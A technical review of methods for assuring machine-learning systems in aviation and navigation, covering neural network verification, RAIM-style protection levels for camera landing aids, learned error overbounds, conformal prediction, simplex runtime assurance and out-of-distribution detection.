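*Formal verification* aims to prove that every input in a chosen region gives an acceptable output, or to find a counterexample. The result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. One approach is to write the network's calculations as constraints and have a solver search the region for an input that gives a bad output. If the solver shows that there is none, every output in the region is acceptable. The search can be slow because each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to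 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Another approach is *over-approximation*, which calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Take a tiny network with an input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose y must stay below 0.8. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.5 and 1. That range is too wide to prove the property because the calculation treats the terms as independent, although both depend on x. Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. For x from 0 to 0.5, y is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1, y is at most 0.75. These three calculations prove the property for every x from 0 to 1. Over-approximation can fail to prove a true property, but it can't prove a false one unless the software has a bug.

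ACAS Xu became a standard test case for these methods. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs. Researchers wrote ten properties for it, including that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

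The MLEAP consortium repeated the exercise with a newer tool, nnenum. The tool proved seven of the ten properties for every network they applied to, and found 35 counterexamples to one property and one counterexample to each of two others. nnenum doesn't show how far the unsafe region extends around a counterexample, so engineers would need another method to decide where a fallback should take over.

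Proofs about a network's individual answers also don't guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart throughout an encounter. EASA's report cites an analysis in which the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before a near mid-air collision. The likely cause was a jump in the angle to the other aircraft from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

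Verification has since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, the three best tools took about one to five seconds for each of the first 28 ACAS Xu checks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 for the previous year.

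The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. But it settled only 123 of 200 problems for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the type of network and the size of the region as well as the number of parameters.

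The verification tools can give wrong answers. The organisers counted 58 incorrect or unsupported answers from nnenum and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a false proof there would be hard to catch because the designers of those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

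### Stable answers can be wrong

Most proofs about perception networks are local. They show that small changes to one particular input x don't change the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The MLEAP consortium used Numalis's own software to prove this for the damage detector on 48 photographs, allowing each pixel in and around a detected mark to vary by up to one brightness level in either direction. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, that allows 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible images. Each check took about half an hour. For larger changes, the over-approximation was too wide to prove anything. The consortium had also replaced one of the network's functions to make the analysis faster, so the proofs apply to the modified network.

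The detector correctly classified only 61 of the 105 marks in the photographs. Its wrong answers were as provably stable as its right ones. The original network also did much worse when the consortium blurred or brightened the photographs, changes that could easily occur in a camera's images.

The consortium also carried out what it believes was the first formal analysis of a speech recognition system, and found that part of one transcript stayed the same under slight noise. But in ordinary tests, another of the project's speech models had a word error rate of about 90% for speakers with German, Swiss-German and Swiss-French accents.

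### The specification gap

An aircraft operator wants to know whether the detector finds dents in any light that the operational design domain allows. To prove that it does, engineers would need a mathematical definition of the images that show a dent. ACAS Xu's properties are easier to write formally because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. No formula defines which pixels make up a runway or which spectra contain jamming. If engineers could write a complete one, they could use it as the detector and wouldn't need a learned model. The difference between what users need and what engineers can state formally is called the *specification gap*.

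In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel develop a network to find airport signs in camera images. They require it to work "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility", but define neither condition. They then treat the training dataset itself as the model's requirements and review it for accuracy and consistency. Their final synthetic dataset has 500 images from four airports. If none of them shows a wet sign at dusk, the requirements don't cover that case, and testing the model against those requirements won't reveal the omission.

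One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The designers connected it to a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent the surroundings. Verification tools can then check whole ranges of positions, and nine of them settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. However, the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

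Another set of 100 properties uses detailed scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of the properties, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

Engineers can also prove narrower requirements. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, along with properties to check, such as whether the estimate stays within a given range when the sensor readings are within certain limits. Seven tools proved or disproved all 62 properties, and 17 were false. A developer could fix such faults before the system enters service.

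Physics describes how a radio signal changes along its path, so engineers could take a recording and define every version of it that is up to 3 decibels stronger or weaker, or has an echo up to a microsecond late. Proving that a jamming detector gives the same answer for all of them would be more useful than a proof about arbitrary small changes. But it wouldn't reveal that a detector relies on a faint tone from the receiver's amplifier, because every version would contain the tone. Engineers would have to include recordings without the tone, and they would only think of that if they already suspected the problem.

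### Small tabular models and large perception networks

These methods are much more useful for a small model with a few meaningful inputs than for a large network that processes images, sound or raw radio signals.

| Method | Small tabular model | Large perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Can cover the whole domain if its limits are known | Can find wrong labels and gaps in listed conditions, but can't establish completeness |
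| Generalisation bounds | Can limit the average error to a few per cent with enough data | Were vacuous in MLEAP; newer ones can be useful, but still only for average error |
| Formal verification | Can prove or disprove stated properties for every input, often in seconds | Mostly proves that answers are stable near individual examples |

A small model can still lack a usable specification. Kim and Seo's classifiers for reflected satellite signals use only three measurements, so it may well be feasible to verify them over the whole range of inputs. But the same measurements can require different labels in different surroundings, so no formula based on the measurements alone can always give the right one. Engineers therefore couldn't prove that the labels are correct, though they could try to prove that a weaker signal never changes the label from "reflected" to "direct".

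For large networks, the MLEAP consortium recommends formal methods for checking stability in normal conditions, and statistical tests or expert-designed scenarios for unusual ones. If formal methods find a barely visible change to an image that makes a runway detector fail the stability check, that is a good reason to reject or retrain the detector. If they find none, the developer still has to test the detector with haze, glare and a different camera.

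## Can a learned navigation system state an error bound that holds?

Pilots can rely on satellite navigation, even though it sometimes makes large errors, because the receiver computes a protection level, or upper bound on the error, along with each position. If that bound exceeds the alert limit, the crew uses another aid. The position can be poor fairly often without danger, as long as the error almost never exceeds the bound. Users could rely on a learned system in the same way if it could compute a bound that holds.

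The event to avoid is *hazardous misleading information*, a position error above the alert limit that occurs while the receiver's consistency check passes. Its probability is

P( |x̂ − x| > ℓ and ‖r‖ < τ )

where x̂ is the computed coordinate, x the true one and ℓ the alert limit. The residual r is the part of the measurements that the computed position can't account for, and τ is the largest residual the check accepts. A large error that fails the check costs availability but misleads nobody.

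### How RAIM turns a consistency check into a bound

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is the standard way to compute the check and the bound inside a satellite receiver. It needs more measurements than unknowns so that the receiver can test whether the measurements are consistent with one another.

Take the simplest case, a receiver that averages four measurements of one coordinate. If one measurement has a bias b, the average shifts by b/4. The biased measurement is then 3b/4 away from the average and the other three are each b/4 away, so the residual has length

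√( (3b/4)² + 3(b/4)² ) ≈ 0.87b

The residual is about three and a half times the error, which makes the fault fairly easy to detect. But if all four measurements share the same bias b, the average shifts by the full b and the residual is zero, so no threshold can detect the fault.

This is why RAIM can't bound the effect of every conceivable fault. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, explain that without some restriction on the faults, the protection level would be infinite. RAIM therefore works from a list of fault hypotheses, such as "no fault", "only measurement 1 is faulty" and so on. Each hypothesis Hᵢ has a probability, and the protection level PL is the smallest bound for which

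Σ P(Hᵢ) · P( |x̂ − x| > PL and ‖r‖ < τ | Hᵢ ) ≤ I − P_NM

Here, I is the allowed integrity risk and P_NM is the probability of all the fault combinations not on the list. Designers usually divide the allowed risk among the hypotheses and bound each one separately.

Suppose that each of the four measurements has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault. The allowed risk is 1 in 100,000, half for noise and half for faults. The calculation then goes as follows:

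1. A threshold of 5.1 m limits false alarms to about one in 100,000 fault-free cases.
2. The chance that one of the four measurements is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. To stay within its half of the risk, the check may miss 0.000005/0.0004 of those faults, or 1 in 80.
3. A bias of 8.3 m in one measurement produces a residual of 7.2 m, which noise reduces to below the threshold 1 time in 80. That bias shifts the average by 2.1 m.
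4. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.5 m. A margin of 4.6 standard deviations, or 2.3 m, covers all but 1 case in 200,000.

The protection level is the sum of the last two figures, 4.4 m, so the position would be good enough for an operation with a 10-metre alert limit. However, if all four measurements had a bias of 20 m, the protection level would still be 4.4 m, because it depends on the geometry and the assumed noise and faults, which a shared bias doesn't change.

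Satellites sometimes share an error. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2002 a wrong ionospheric correction caused range errors of up to 16 m on several GPS satellites at once. Advanced RAIM, the successor to the original single-fault method, adds hypotheses in which several satellites, or a whole constellation such as Galileo, fail together. Years of satellite monitoring provide the probabilities for these hypotheses.

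### Protection levels for a camera

A camera-based landing aid can use the same mathematics. Once the network has marked the runway's corners, a program finds the aircraft position and orientation from which the real corners would appear closest to the marked points. Each of the four corners provides a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, for a total of eight numbers. Solving for position and orientation uses six, which leaves two for a consistency check.

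Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus built the fault-detection part first. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), they trained networks on about 10,000 runway images to output a location and an uncertainty for each runway corner. The average error on other images from the same dataset was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. On one image, a network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When the researchers added an error of that size to the predictions for all the validation images, the residuals were clearly larger than the ordinary ones.

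That is good evidence that the check catches one kind of fault of one size, but it doesn't show that the check would catch every fault at the far end of the runway. Two wrong corners can corrupt four numbers, but the residual has only two dimensions, so some combinations of errors will leave no residual.

In August 2026 Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, added protection levels. They assumed the same risks as in the four-measurement example: a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault in each corner and an allowed risk of 1 in 100,000. They also assumed that the noise in each coordinate is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. For a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, seen from 2 km away, the protection levels were as follows:

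| Direction | Camera estimates position and orientation | Another instrument supplies orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | more than 700 m | less than 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m sideways, 6 m vertical |

The bound along the runway is large because a runway seen head-on looks much the same from slightly nearer or farther away. Moving forward also changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the camera, so it helps to get the orientation from an inertial sensor. The vertical bound of 6 m would then satisfy even the strictest Category I alert limit of 10 m, but the bound along the runway would still exceed the 40 m horizontal limit. Error along the runway also affects the vertical direction, because on a three-degree descent an error of 140 m changes the correct height by about 7 m.

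Marking more points along the runway's edges reduces the error bound, or protection level. At 1 km, the protection level along the runway fell from over 400 m with four points to less than 26 m with 30. The part due to noise shrinks with the square root of the number of points, and the part due to undetected faults shrinks faster. Both parts are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise would halve the protection level.

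These numbers are only as reliable as the assumed noise and fault rates. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated a fault rate for corners predicted by a network, and that using the bounds in operation would require a limit on that rate and a check of the stated uncertainties.

At such low risks, small errors in the stated uncertainties greatly change how often a bound fails. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, a margin of 4.6 stated standard deviations is only about 3.8 actual ones, and noise would exceed it about once in 7,000 cases instead of once in 200,000.

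Assuming a bell curve also makes very strict requirements look easy to meet. If the allowed risk in the runway example were cut fifty-fold, to the 2×10⁻⁷ that ICAO sets for Category I, the protection levels would grow by only about a fifth under a bell curve. If the probability of a large error instead fell with the fifth power of its size, the noise margin would have to more than double. A few thousand images are not enough to tell which case applies, because the errors that would distinguish them are too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

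### What real landing images add

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more data. Airbus's internal dataset contains over a million real images from day and night approaches to several airports, starting about 6 km from the runway. The researchers left an existing corner-finding network unchanged and trained an extra component to predict the uncertainty of each corner. They then adjusted the predicted uncertainties using separate images.

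In familiar conditions the result was well calibrated. For example, regions meant to contain the true corner 95% of the time did so about 95% of the time. The bell curve fitted these errors much better than those of similar networks that locate people's joints in photographs, which made large errors more often than the curve predicts. But the coverage test leaves out the extreme tails. Even if it included them, it couldn't measure a failure rate of one in five million, because the test set contains only roughly 100,000 images, many of them from the same approaches.

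The uncertainty estimates were less reliable for the aircraft's position than for the corners in the image. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this partly to their linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate at long range, where a small pixel error can cause a large position error. The calculation also treats the camera's optics and mounting as perfectly known. An error in either affects every corner, and predicting the corners more accurately can't remove it.

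The most worrying result comes from an approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, in fog, which differed from the training data. The system failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimate did not consistently increase, so a protection level computed from that estimate could stay small while the error grew.

### Can one image provide independent measurements?

RAIM's arithmetic works for a camera only if errors in the detected runway corners are mostly independent. Some faults, such as a shadow across one corner, affect only that corner. But all the corners are detected using the same image, lens, network and runway map, so fog, glare or a bent camera mount can affect them all.

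If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the four points leave almost no residual, yet the computed position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect the fault if the pixel errors are perfectly correlated. It also can't detect any other set of errors that matches what the camera would see from a different position.

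Shared faults greatly increase the calculated risk. If each of four corners fails independently once in 10,000 images, two or more fail together about 6 times in 100 million. That is negligible compared with the runway study's allowed risk of 1 in 100,000, but almost a third of ICAO's limit for Category I. If one in ten of the faulty images instead has a fault that affects several corners, the probability of a shared fault rises to about 4 in 100,000, which is four times the study's allowed risk and 200 times the Category I limit. Not every shared fault would cause an error above the alert limit, but RAIM couldn't identify the ones that would.

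Extra points from the same network reduce noise less than they would if their errors were independent. If the errors of any two points have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 30 points leaves twice as much noise as it would with independent errors. At that correlation, the noise never falls below about a third of a single point's, however many points the network adds.

The points from one image therefore shouldn't count as separate measurements unless tests show how often they fail together. It is safer to add a hypothesis in which the whole image is faulty, much as Advanced RAIM allows for the failure of a whole constellation. Under that hypothesis the camera has no good measurements, so it can't provide a finite protection level by itself. The system needs another source, such as satellite navigation, an inertial sensor or a radio altimeter.

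A camera complements satellite navigation well because spoofing doesn't alter the image and fog doesn't block the satellite signals. But the two systems aren't completely independent if both rely on the same runway coordinates.

### Bounds that survive addition

The position error is a weighted sum of the range errors from all the satellites, and each range error has several sources. A bound on each source is useful only if engineers can combine these bounds into a bound on the position error.

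Combining ordinary intervals for separate errors can give a much wider bound on their sum than combining the error distributions. Suppose ten independent errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, and their sum may exceed its upper bound only once in 1,000 times. An engineer who has only an interval for each error must allow for the worst possible combination of errors. Each interval may then fail only once in 10,000 times, which requires a bound of 3.7 m per error and 37 m for the sum. An engineer who knows the distributions can calculate that the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2 m and set the bound at 9.8 m.

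Real errors rarely follow a bell curve exactly. *Gaussian overbounding* replaces each real distribution with a bell curve that has at least as much probability in its tails. If F(x) is the probability that the real error is below x, and G(x) is the same probability for the bell curve, then

G(x) ≥ F(x) in the lower half of the distribution, and G(x) ≤ F(x) in the upper half

*Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes when this property carries over to sums. The original method requires independent errors whose distributions are symmetric with a single peak. Reflections in cities violate the symmetry and single-peak conditions because they usually make the measured distance too long. A later method, paired overbounding, handles lopsided errors by using one bell curve for each side.

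Bounding errors with a bell curve reduces availability, because a few unusually large errors force the curve to be wide everywhere. Yan and colleagues simulated vertical protection levels worldwide, using errors modelled on real data. With GPS alone, the bell-curve method gave a protection level of 50 m at the 99.5th percentile. Adding Galileo raised it above 60 m because Galileo's errors had heavier tails, even though having more satellites in view should help. A method that followed the real shape of the errors kept the protection level below 40 m, and could support an operation with a 35 m alert limit more than 92% of the time.

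### Training a network to output overbounds

Classical overbounds usually use a single curve for all conditions, so a satellite high in a clear sky gets the same bound as one low behind a building. Liu and colleagues trained networks to output a bell curve for each situation, using inputs such as the satellite's elevation, direction and signal strength.

Part of the training penalty makes the network estimate 100 quantiles of the error, the values that 1%, 2%, 3% and so on of the errors fall below. The bounding curve must lie on the safe side of these estimates. Another part penalises the gap between the curve and the quantiles to keep the bound from being uselessly wide. The researchers trained five copies of the network with different random seeds and used the most conservative result for each tail.

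They tested the method on three kinds of error. The widths below are for intervals that the error should fall outside at most once in 1,000 times on each side.

| Error | Width with existing method | Width with learned method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections in a city (multipath) | 315 m | 54 m | 83% |
| Ionosphere, disturbed days | 3.5 m | 1.0 m | 72% |
| Troposphere (lower atmosphere) | 10.3 cm | 9.7 cm | 6% |

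The learned bounds held in all three tests. The reduction for multipath is less impressive than it looks, because the existing method had no information about elevation or signal strength. The ionospheric comparison is fairer because its baseline, the method used in satellite correction services, already adjusts the bound for two measures of how well nearby observations cover the location. The learned method used exact values of these measures, whereas the existing one sorts them into 40 bins, and the best version of the learned method also used elevation. It had over three million samples from geomagnetic storms between 2020 and mid-2025. The tropospheric errors were already close to a bell curve, so a learned bound could improve little on the existing one.

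The mathematical guarantee covers less than the word "overbound" suggests. Training enforces the bound only at the chosen quantiles. To extend it to the values in between, Liu and colleagues assume that the real error distribution is continuous and has no gaps in the range covered, and that neither its quantiles nor those of the bounding curve change too quickly from one level to the next. The bound then holds throughout the range if

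m > (L₁ + L₂) · h

where m is the smallest safety margin at any of the chosen quantiles, h is the largest spacing between them, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the real and bounding quantiles can change. L₁ describes the real errors, so engineers have to estimate it or assume it.

The range also has to stop short of zero probability. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about 1%, so even the once-in-1,000 bounds in the table lie outside it. Those bounds rely on the bell curve still bounding the real errors beyond the range, which it did in these tests, but there is no comparable evidence at one in five million.

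All three datasets came from Hong Kong, so the bounds may also fail in a new location. The relationship between the inputs and the error can change from place to place (concept shift), so a narrow bound learned in one district may be wrong in another. A single wide bound can cover some unexpected changes because it leaves more margin. Combining the bounds also requires the errors to be independent, but one glass tower can reflect the signals of several satellites and cause related errors in all of them.

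### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* can put a bound on the error of any model without assuming a bell curve. It uses a calibration set of cases that the model didn't train on and whose correct answers are known. Suppose there are 999 such cases and the engineer wants a bound that holds 99% of the time. The engineer ranks the 999 errors by size and uses the 990th as the bound. If the next case comes from the same mix, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of falling within the bound. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate α,

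P(new error ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − α

In *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees*, Zhou, Peng and Long (2025) applied conformal prediction to models that locate a device inside a building from Wi-Fi signal strength. Their model was right almost 100% of the time on its training data but only 85% of the time on test data. The sets of possible locations produced by conformal prediction still contained the true location about as often as intended, because the method produces larger sets when the model is weaker.

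The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration and operational cases together wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Zhou and colleagues list several ways positioning can violate this. Signal strengths change when people move furniture or a crowd arrives, successive points on a path resemble one another, and a new device may measure signals differently. For a jamming detector, calibrating in one Jammertest area and operating in the other would seriously violate the assumption.

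Even if the data are exchangeable, meeting aviation's limits takes millions of calibration approaches. With n approaches, the method returns an infinite bound whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). A finite bound at an integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷ therefore needs almost 5 million approaches, and that bound would be the largest error among them. The 1 − α guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 5 million approaches, there is a 37% chance that the engineer's set gives a bound that fails more often than allowed. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 15 million approaches, the same number a failure-free test requires.

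The guarantee also averages over conditions, as a count of failure-free approaches does. If severe ionospheric disturbance affects one approach in 1,000, a bound that fails in one of every 5,000 disturbed approaches, and never otherwise, still meets an overall limit of 2×10⁻⁷. But ICAO's requirement applies to any approach, and a crew flying through the disturbance would face 1,000 times the allowed risk. Engineers could calibrate separately for disturbed conditions, but they would need millions of disturbed approaches. Liu and colleagues note that no method can guarantee exact coverage in every situation without further assumptions about the data.

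Conformal prediction suits tasks with looser limits. A network planner who wants a signal-strength estimate to hold at 95% of sites could calibrate it with a few hundred representative measurements.

### Turning a candidate bound into a protection level

A learned system can output a number labelled a protection level long before anyone has shown that it qualifies as one. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for road tunnels that combines cameras, satellite fixes at the entrance and optical fibres that sense passing vehicles. It calls the system's output a "candidate conservative bound" until tests establish how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it warns users.

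For a landing camera, engineers should measure how often the error exceeds the bound separately for fog, night, low sun and each type of runway, because an average could hide a failure like the one at Charlotte. They also need a reference that doesn't share the camera's errors. Klushyn and colleagues evaluated the aircraft's position using differential GPS, which corrects satellite positions with data from a ground station. Hand-labelled corners in a foggy image would be a weaker reference, because the fog affects the labels too. In a similar example from Saad Saoud and colleagues, if the tunnel's cameras helped to map the fibre, engineers need another reference to test the complete system.

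The warning has to meet requirements for a whole operation, and a limit for each image doesn't ensure that. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm in 100,000 estimates. Valentin and colleagues' networks process at least 30 images a second, or 450 in 15 seconds. At those rates, if the noise in each image were independent and every alarm interrupted guidance, the chance of an interruption in 15 seconds would be about 0.45%, over 500 times what ICAO allows for Category I. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce interruptions but use part of the six seconds allowed for a warning.

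Saad Saoud and colleagues propose four stages of evidence: replaying recorded data, trials in a controlled tunnel, trials in ordinary traffic, and long-term monitoring with maintenance records and communication faults. Developers may claim only what the completed stages support. By that standard, the simulated runway study shows how to calculate a bound, and Airbus's recorded approaches show that the uncertainties are realistic in familiar conditions, but neither establishes an operational protection level.

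The rate of shared faults is the hardest number to obtain. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent images without a fault would support the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single corner. If the camera has to work alone and shared faults may use half of the Category I risk, engineers would need 30 million independent images without a shared fault. Adding a second, independent source of position that detects all but one in 1,000 dangerous camera faults would reduce this to 30,000. The engineers would then have to show that the second source achieves this detection rate, including in the conditions that make the camera fail.

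## Can a system detect that its model is out of its depth and hand over safely?

If a second source catches nearly all of a landing camera's dangerous faults, engineers have to prove much less about the camera itself. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which a simple component checks a complicated one during operation and hands over to a fallback when it finds a problem. Runtime assurance works best when engineers can define the problem exactly, as with an aircraft about to hit the ground. It is much less dependable when the monitor has to detect inputs unlike the training data.

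### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

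In this case a person failed, but the same system could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. The standard design, called the *simplex architecture*, has a high-performance controller that hasn't been fully verified, a simpler one that has, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. For example, the F-16's system can pull the aircraft up but can't fly a mission.

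The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The switching point therefore depends on the fallback, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

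If the monitor and fallback keep the system safe whatever the model does, the safety proof doesn't depend on the model. Unlike a count of failure-free approaches, the proof therefore remains valid after the model is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the model itself.

For drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two of the standard's more demanding principles. First, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the model's job requires. Second, the model may operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe.

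The second principle is easy to break. In Elnashar's simulations, only the neural receiver worked when the phone was moving fast. A monitor that treated high speed as unfamiliar would hand the connection to the conventional receiver, which had failed under those conditions.

The F-16's collision avoidance system needs a trustworthy position to predict a collision. If a learned model supplies the position in a navigation system, the monitor can't rely on that position and needs another way to check it.

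### How long does a handover take?

The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divides the handover into delays for input, decision and starting the fallback, followed by the time the fallback takes to work. Suppose an aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second on a three-degree path, so it descends 3.7 metres every second. With some plausible times for each step, the handover looks like this:

| Step | Assumed time | Height lost |
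|---|---|---|
| Sensors deliver data and the input manager checks them | 0.5 s | 2 m |
| Monitor decides and the switch operates | 2 s | 7 m |
| Fallback starts by alerting the pilot | 0.5 s | 2 m |
| Pilot responds and the aircraft stops descending | 5 s | up to 18 m |

The total is 8 seconds and up to 29 metres, nearly half the 61-metre (200-foot) height at which a pilot on a Category I approach must see the runway. The monitor must trigger with at least that much margin. ICAO's six-second limit covers only the time until the warning arrives, so the pilot's response time is additional.

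Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, used a simplified simulation of a mobile network to measure how much service suffers when handover is delayed. In each run, one of 150 learned controllers replaced a trusted one just as conditions changed. Leaving the new controller in charge produced an average service shortfall of 47.0 units. Returning to the old controller when performance fell too far cut this to 20.5. Blending the two controllers, and reducing the new one's share when the network became less stable, cut it to 7.6.

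Kumar then delayed only the corrective commands. With a delay of five control steps, the shortfall was back to 46.3 with the first method and 35.0 with blending. The steps have no fixed length, so the result doesn't give a delay limit in milliseconds. Kumar found no such limit in the 3GPP work items either, although they include fallback. Kumar recommends that each node have a conventional fallback it can start by itself, because the link that would carry the command may have failed.

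### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitors reject an output when the model's confidence score is low. They add almost no computation, but they can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this problem in radio fingerprinting, where a network may confidently identify an unknown transmitter as one it was trained on.

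Other monitors compare the network's internal representation of an input, its *features*, with those of the training examples. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new input's features, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how much the features vary, individually and together. The formula gives the same weight to a difference of 10 units in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 as to a difference of 1 unit in a feature with a standard deviation of 1. It can therefore miss a large change in a feature that varied widely in training.

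A monitor can compare the outputs of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, and reject inputs on which they disagree. But the models can agree and still be wrong, as they were for 9.2% of the confident, unanimous labels from Kim and Seo's satellite classifiers. Physical consistency checks, such as the RAIM-style test for runway corners, don't depend on whether an input looks familiar, but they miss errors that are consistent with a wrong but plausible position.

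Benchmarks usually set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for image models on 17 datasets. Each detector accepted at least 89% of the unfamiliar images on its worst dataset. The detectors' ranking also changed between datasets. On bird photographs, a detector that measured how strongly an image matched its best label accepted 2% of unfamiliar images, while one that measured how far that label stood out from the others accepted 23%. The second detector did better on ImageNet. Combining both kinds of evidence cut the second detector's average acceptance of unfamiliar images from 42.6% to 30.5%, which is still too high for a safety monitor.

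Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder when familiar ones change in appearance. One test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) included sketches and other altered images of familiar objects. Existing detectors accepted 79–98% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, and the best version of the paper's method accepted 56%. A landing camera would face a similar problem if it had to accept a familiar runway in unusual light but reject a taxiway.

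*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. In one test, the network classified skin lesions, and the unfamiliar images had ink marks on the skin. Most detectors were worse at noticing marks whose colour differed from the lesions, even though a person might find those easier to see. For such marks, the 13 methods based mainly on the network's outputs, including an ensemble, scored between 60 and 75 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

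Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points when the colour differed, compared with 1.5 for output-based methods. Anthony and colleagues found that colour mostly affected features that already varied widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those features less weight. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but engineers can do this only if they already know that colour is the problem.

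A monitor can do better when engineers know which changes matter. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) describes a monitor for a neural 5G receiver. The monitor looks for changes in the type of radio path, the phone's speed and the spread of echo delays. In simulation, it detected these with accuracies of 99%, 97% and 78%, respectively.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error. After training at 18–20 metres per second, the neural receiver beat a conventional one at 1 metre per second. After training at 0–2 metres per second, it did worse than the conventional receiver at 4 metres per second or more. A monitor that rejected every new speed would switch off the better receiver in the first case.

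### Why no detector works everywhere

A detector normally learns only from familiar inputs but has to reject kinds of input absent from its training data. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that no method can learn to do this in general without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. If the same input can occur in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, no detector can always identify which conditions produced it.

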